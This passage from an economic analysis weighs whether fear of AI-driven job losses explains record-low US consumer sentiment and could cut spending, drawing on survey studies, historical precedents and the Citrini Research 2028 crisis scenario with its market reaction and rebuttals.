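Newspapers are also only one source of news, so to account for social media, Morris used polls that asked how closely people follow politics or how often they post about it. In an October 2025 poll of 1,567 people, 41% of the least engaged said prices were the country's most important problem, compared with 25% of the most engaged. If media exposure caused the anger about prices, we would expect the most engaged to name prices more often. But people who follow politics closely know of more problems they could name, and someone who names corruption or immigration may be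 just as gloomy about the economy.

None of Morris's models includes fear of AI, or even how many people expect to lose their jobs. The Michigan survey asks people whether they expect unemployment to change, so a researcher could add the answers to one of his models and see whether its predictions improve. If they barely improved, fear about jobs would probably not be a major missing cause. It would be hard to isolate the effect of AI even with this test, because people expect unemployment to rise for many reasons. Almost nobody mentioned AI before 2025, so a model fitted to decades of earlier data could easily miss its effect.

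### Distrust of economic policy

Wolfers, who works at the University of Michigan, thinks the missing cause is a loss of confidence in the people who run the economy. The Michigan survey asks whether the government is doing a good or a poor job on economic policy. In late 2024, "poor" answers exceeded "good" answers by 14 percentage points. By May 2026 the gap was 66 points, above the previous record of 52, set in 2011 when the government came close to defaulting on its debt.

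He compared these verdicts with the part of sentiment that inflation and unemployment can't explain, for every month since 1978. When the verdict worsened by 10 points, sentiment was typically about 4.5 points lower. At that rate, the change in the verdict since late 2024 would correspond to a fall of about 23 points. The index actually fell by 27 points between November 2024 and May 2026.

This doesn't prove that distrust caused the gloom. The gloom may have come first, with people who feel poor blaming the government for it. Wolfers answers in *Words Can Hurt the Economy* (2026) that a general bad mood should affect every question about equally. But distrust of the government correlates closely with people's answers about the future, and not with their answers on whether it is a good time to buy a house.

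Wolfers's answer helps rule out a vague bad mood, but not a specific fear about the future. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs might give bleak answers about the next five years and condemn the government for doing nothing. Most people surveyed by Blue Rose Research said they were concerned about the lack of a government plan for AI job losses, so some of the distrust Wolfers measured could reflect fear of AI.

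AI fear probably doesn't explain much of the gloom, judging by what people told the survey about economic news. In 2025 a record number complained about the government, mostly about tariffs. In 2026 the main complaints were about high prices and petrol. Wolfers himself claims only that distrust is a plausible candidate that fits the key facts, and he concedes that it explains the past year and a half better than the gap that opened in 2020.

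### Party politics and the survey's own changes

Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser at the White House, has dismissed the Michigan index as a survey of how Democrats feel. Politics does strongly affect it. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* reports that over three months in 2026, Republicans scored 55 points higher than Democrats on average. The gap between the richest and poorest thirds of households was only 13 points. In the spring of 2008, the gap between the parties was less than 20 points.

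When an election changes the party in power, voters can change their view of the economy within a week, too little time for prices and wages to change much. Axios' *Trump's victory sparks consumer confidence surge* (2024) reports that a daily index from the polling company Morning Consult turned positive within a week of the 2024 election, for the first time since June 2021, because Republicans had become so much more optimistic.

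Still, partisanship doesn't explain why both parties became gloomier. Republican and Democratic sentiment fell together in early 2026 as petrol prices rose, and Republicans were gloomier than at their low point in the pandemic. Independents who lean towards neither party have also become more pessimistic since then.

The survey's methods may account for some of the low readings. In 2024 the university replaced telephone interviews with web questionnaires, and the share of Republicans among respondents fell at about the same time. Stay-At-Home Macro calculates that with the earlier mix of parties, the index would have been 7 points higher in the spring of 2026 and would not have hit a record low. Subtracting those 7 points from Wolfers's 30-point gap could count part of the same effect twice, because he had already corrected for the change to web interviews.

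The size of the gap between mood and economic data also depends on the index. According to *Good Macro, Bad Micro*, the Michigan index shows the largest gap, while the Conference Board's measure shows little sign of one, although that measure has declined since 2025. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) uses daily measures of sentiment to correct for possible biases in the Michigan index. If some of the gap comes from how the University of Michigan finds and questions people, that part doesn't need to be explained by AI or anything else in the economy.

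Party differences can also mislead anyone who looks for an AI effect by comparing individuals. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious in YouGov's September survey, and they were also far gloomier about the economy. A researcher who ignored party would therefore find that people who fear AI are more pessimistic than others, even if the fear had no effect on their outlook.

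### Weak hiring

Wolfers's prediction of 82 uses the unemployment rate, which can stay low even when employers hire few people. The prediction can therefore overstate how healthy the economy feels to a graduate looking for work or a worker who wants to leave a bad job. In *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes*, Krugman listed scarce entry-level jobs, more expensive petrol, and higher mortgage and car loan rates among the reasons for Americans to be unhappy in the spring of 2026. Even so, he found it puzzling that sentiment had fallen to the lowest level on record, below where it had been in far worse times.

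Weak hiring is the hardest of these explanations to separate from AI because AI may be one of its causes. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't establish that it is. If software has replaced some entry-level jobs, people who can't find one have a reason to be gloomy regardless of any forecast.

Warnings may still affect how people explain their situation. A father whose daughter can't find work may blame AI if he has read about Amodei's forecast, and tariffs or the president if he hasn't. The university would count him as mentioning AI only in the first case, but his answers to the five questions, and so the index, would be the same in both.

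## Whether fear of AI changes what people spend

People who expect to lose their income often spend less, so forecasting mass unemployment could help cause some of it. But in 2026 Americans kept spending while saying in surveys that they felt terrible, and nobody appears to have traced a fall in household spending to a warning about AI.

### How fear could become a slump

An insurance clerk who reads that AI will soon do her job might save her money instead of replacing her car, even though her salary hasn't changed. If many customers do the same, the car dealer might cut a salesman's hours, and the salesman might stop eating out. The restaurant might then hire one fewer waiter, although AI hasn't replaced anyone.

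Suppose the clerk takes home $5,000 a month, spends $4,800 and puts $200 into a retirement account. She has no other savings. If she lost her job, she would expect to search for six months, receive $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits and cut her spending to $3,600. She would be short by $1,600 a month, or $9,600 over the six months. To save that much over two years, she cuts her spending now by $400 a month, or 8.3%.

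If 5% of households react as she does, those households normally spend as much as the average household, and consumer spending makes up 70% of the economy, then consumer spending falls by about 0.42% and output by 0.29%. If every dollar of lost sales also takes a dollar from somebody's income, and people who lose income cut their own spending by half of the loss, the successive rounds of cuts (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) double the first effect, and output ends up 0.58% lower. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by half a percentage point for each 1% of lost output, so it would go up by about 0.3 of a point.

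That would put roughly half a million Americans out of work, but it wouldn't cause a recession in an economy growing at 2% or more. On the same assumptions, about a quarter of all households would have to react like the clerk to reduce output by 3%. The effect would fade once those households had saved enough. It would also fulfil very little of Dario Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment.

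The example probably overstates the damage in some ways, because part of the cut would fall on imported goods and the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates. The damage could also be larger than in the example, because layoffs might frighten other households and worried employers might stop hiring. The least certain number is the 5% share of households. A severe forecast barely changed workers' expectations in the experiment by Aoki and colleagues, so a single warning is unlikely to make one household in twenty save an extra 8% of its budget, though years of warnings might do more.

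### Spending after the crash of 1929

*Nobel laureate economist Robert Shiller*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes part of an essay by Shiller. In that part, he says the stock market crash couldn't have caused the Great Depression, since only about 2% of households owned shares. He instead blames a collapse in consumer spending, which he says the economist Christina Romer attributed to sudden uncertainty about future incomes.

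Romer (1990), in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression*, argues that the 1929 stock market crash made people uncertain about their future income. Spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, fell drastically in late 1929, while spending on perishable goods rose slightly. A family unsure of its income can put off buying a car until the future is clearer, whereas a family that has already become poor will probably economise on food too. Romer also found that forecasters had become less sure of their predictions.

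Her study supports the idea that households can cut spending before they lose any income. But their uncertainty followed a real financial collapse, not a frightening story. She also describes the uncertainty as temporary, so it helps explain how the Depression began but not why it lasted for years.

Shiller has argued that fear of machines made the Depression worse. According to Business Insider, he thinks people spent less because they worried that robots would permanently take their jobs. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (Shiller, 2019) shows that the phrase "technological unemployment" became much more common in books in the 1920s and 1930s. This is weak evidence about spending, because authors write more about unemployment when there is more of it.

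Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024) provide better modern evidence on uncertainty in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*. In September 2020, they ran an experiment with about 10,000 households in six euro-area countries. They told some randomly chosen households what professional forecasters expected for economic growth, how much the forecasters disagreed, or both, and told a control group nothing. In October and January, they asked all the households what they had spent.

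The information made households less uncertain on average, and they spent 0.5% to 0.8% more than the control group. Coibion and colleagues compared the different messages to separate the effects of uncertainty and pessimism, and found that people who were less sure about growth spent less even when they expected the same growth. The effect was largest among people who worked in riskier industries or held risky investments.

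An AI warning could therefore reduce spending without convincing anyone that the worst will happen. A worker who hears Amodei predict mass unemployment and Marc Andreessen predict stagnation may feel less able to plan. But the experiment took place during the pandemic and concerned growth over the following year, and its participants read nothing about AI. An earlier American study that Coibion and colleagues cite found that uncertainty has at most modest effects on household spending.

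### Roosevelt's radio talk

Shiller also cites research on Franklin Roosevelt's radio talk of 28 April 1935, one of his "fireside chats". Radio ownership varied widely, so Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, could compare cities where many people could hear the talk with cities where fewer could. He used weekly bank debits (payments out of bank accounts) because they closely followed spending on durable goods. Within two weeks, debits had risen by 3.6% for each standard deviation of extra radio exposure. People in states with more exposure also bought more cars and reduced their bank deposits.

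In the talk Roosevelt said that "Fear is vanishing and confidence is growing on every side", but he also described a $4.8 billion work relief programme and the planned Social Security system, which would include unemployment insurance and help in retirement. Pedemonte found no comparable lasting effect from earlier talks in which Roosevelt announced no policies. People seem to have spent more because they had reason to expect a safer future, rather than because Roosevelt's skill as a speaker had cheered them up.

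This makes the study an awkward precedent for asking AI executives to sound less alarming. It suggests that the insurance clerk would spend more if Congress passed a credible plan to protect her income, and that reassurance from the executives might make little difference. The study also measures the effect of good news in a depression, and the effect of bad news in a growing economy could be larger or smaller.

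### The "Automation Recession"

Journalists called the downturn of 1957 and 1958 the "Automation Recession" because they blamed factory machines. According to Roytburg, later writers described it as an ordinary cyclical dip. In the next recession, unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and Time magazine wrote about "The Automation Jobless". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) concludes that the fear of automation was unfounded.

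In these episodes, people blamed machines for recessions that had other causes, but that doesn't show the fear reduced spending. To establish that, researchers would have to find that worried workers cut back more than other workers with similar incomes. The 1960s are also hard to reconcile with a strong effect. Shiller's 2019 paper describes a new wave of anxiety about automation in that decade and cites a complaint in a 1965 book about a "huge spate of alarmist literature". Yet the American economy grew strongly in those years, and unemployment fell below 4% in 1966.

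### What people do when they expect to lose their jobs

Workers often know something about their own job prospects. In 2004 the economist Melvin Stephens showed that older Americans' estimates of their chance of losing a job helped predict who lost one. In 2017 Nathaniel Hendren found that before people became unemployed, they spent less on food and their spouses were more likely to start working. Neither study involved AI, and workers who have seen their employer's accounts have a much better reason to save than those who have read an essay about AI on X.

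The closest study of fear of AI is about truck drivers. *Essays in Household Finance* (Salman, 2026) examines driving licences in California and New York during a period when Waymo and other companies were testing self-driving cars but self-driving trucks were not yet in wide use. In California, the share of drivers with a commercial licence fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point more in postal areas with robotaxis than elsewhere in the same counties.

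Companies may have chosen those areas for reasons that also affected trucking, so Salman looked for the same pattern in New York. He used Facebook data to estimate how many friends residents of each area had in places with robotaxis. In areas where these friendships were one standard deviation more common, the commercial share fell by an extra 0.23 percentage points, or 9% of its average. The fall was larger among young drivers, who had more of their careers ahead of them.

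Drivers who stayed in the trade worked longer hours and were less likely to have a mortgage. They could have been trying to build up savings and avoid fixed payments. But a driver who saves by working more doesn't have to spend less. The change in shopping that Salman reports was an increase in purchases of alcohol and tobacco, which he suggests is explained by anxiety. Fewer home purchases would still reduce demand for builders, furniture and appliances.

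Salman also describes a self-fulfilling prophecy that works through hiring. If people avoid trucking because they expect machines to take over, companies have to pay drivers more, which gives them a stronger reason to buy the machines. The same could happen in accountancy or law if students believe the executives' forecasts.

These drivers were reacting to working cars that they or their friends could already see on the street. The second half of Salman's dissertation shows that an expectation can affect spending even when the expected event never happens. In 2022 President Biden announced that the government would cancel some student debt, and the Supreme Court later blocked the plan. After the announcement, shops' weekly sales rose by 0.1% for each extra percentage point of a county's population that was eligible. However, the government had promised borrowers a definite sum, and a forecast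 that AI may replace half of some jobs within five years is far vaguer.

### Gloomy answers and strong spending

Much larger changes in expectations have had no visible effect on spending. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou studied the presidential elections of 2008 and 2016. Supporters of the winning party became far more optimistic about the economy than supporters of the losing party, but the economists found no matching change in records of household spending.

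People may answer surveys about the economy partly to support their political side, whereas fear for one's own job is personal. The workers Hendren studied had private reasons to fear for their jobs, and they cut their spending. A forecast that persuades a bookkeeper that her own job will disappear might therefore reduce her spending. A video about extinction that makes her feel vaguely worse about the country is more likely to change her survey answers without changing her spending, as was found with elections.

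The national figures fit this pattern. Consumer spending grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026 despite the low Michigan index. The same happened a year earlier, when spending grew at an annual rate of about 3.5% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate.

Stock market gains may have hidden spending cuts by less wealthy households, and they also create another way for AI to affect spending. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, warn that the AI boom has pushed share valuations towards levels last seen in the dotcom boom. They model falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and project substantial declines in consumer spending, because shareholders would have less wealth. They also find that spending has become more sensitive to share prices over time. A warning about AI that set off such a crash could hurt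 shops even if most of their customers never heard the warning.

### The Citrini scenario

One warning in 2026 helped to move share prices. On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is a fictional memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

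In the story, AI becomes good enough at programming for companies to write their own software or demand large discounts from suppliers. The suppliers respond by laying off staff and spending the savings on AI, and other companies do the same. Office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies sell less and replace more staff with AI to protect their profits. The memo calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake".

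AI assistants also shop around for their users, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' habit or inertia. Delivery apps lose their profits, and payments bypass the credit card networks. Software companies then default on their loans. By the end, lenders begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because borrowers with excellent credit no longer have the incomes the banks relied on.

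Fear has only a small role in the memo's scenario. By early 2027, professionals who still have jobs react like the insurance clerk, saving more and "spending like they might be next", but most of the lost spending comes from people whose incomes have fallen. According to the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. If that is right, and job forecasts had already frightened many well-paid professionals into saving, the strong spending figures for the third quarter of 2026 would be surprising.

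### What happened to share prices

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026) put the tariffs first and worries about AI second. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) also mentioned tension between the United States and Iran. Separating the causes is easier for individual companies:

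| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Yes |
| Visa | 4.5% | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | 9.9% | No |
| IBM | 13.1% | No |

The DoorDash figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2026) and the others from Trading Economics. A food delivery app and three payment companies have little in common except that they appear in the memo, so the memo probably caused much of their fall. The Edge Singapore attributes IBM's worst day since October 2000 to a different cause, Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

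Investors were already nervous before the memo appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the later 1% drop may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Even if the memo caused all of that drop, it was far smaller than the 25% fall that Mitra and Rapach take as their mildest case.

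### The rebuttals

Economists mainly objected to the memo's idea of "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, quotes Gerard MacDonell's reply that production always generates income for someone, who is likely to spend it. In the memo's own example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The employees lose $30 million, but AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices.

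Total spending can fall even though none of the money has disappeared. If the employees used to spend 90% of that $30 million and the people who now receive it spend 40%, consumer spending drops by $15 million, and investment has to make up the difference. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities expects it would, because companies reinvest their profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports Flight's claim that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. That claim is too strong, because a slump requires only that consumer spending and investment together fall short.

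Flight had a stronger objection to the claim that nothing would slow the replacement of office workers. He argued that replacing so many would take vastly more computing power, and the extra demand would make computing more expensive. Companies would stop automating a task once it cost more than paying a person to do it. He also pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, which is evidence against the collapse having already begun but little evidence about what will happen in 2028.

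Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, pointed out that in many of the memo's disasters consumers pay less for things like insurance and holidays. Loeber, in *Contra Citrini7*, argued that institutions change much more slowly than the memo assumes. By contrast, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. That precedent makes it plausible that workers could miss out on the gains for decades, though demand did not collapse in that period. Shiller, who wants people to worry less, conceded in his 2019 paper that no economic theorem guarantees new jobs for workers whom machines replace.

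### Why the memo is not safety advocacy

Several critics used terms from the AI safety dispute. Loeber called the memo "AI doomer fiction", although its preface had rejected almost exactly that description. Bloch wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a cheerful counter-scenario, in answer to "AI labor displacement doomers".

But the memo combines a warning about job losses with a forecast of a financial crash. It doesn't mention extinction or people losing control of AI, and it doesn't call for slowing the technology down. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, writes about investments and says his portfolio has gained more than 200% since May 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). The memo says society still has time to act, but its practical advice is for investors to check which of their holdings depend on assumptions that AI could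 overturn.

People who discuss AI risk didn't regard van Geelen as one of their own either. A post on their forum LessWrong, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, recommended the memo as an interesting view from an outsider. Van Geelen also wasn't committed to a gloomy view of the economy. In June, Citrini (2026) told paying subscribers in *Macro Memo* that the firm remained "medium-term bullish on the US economy and US equities".
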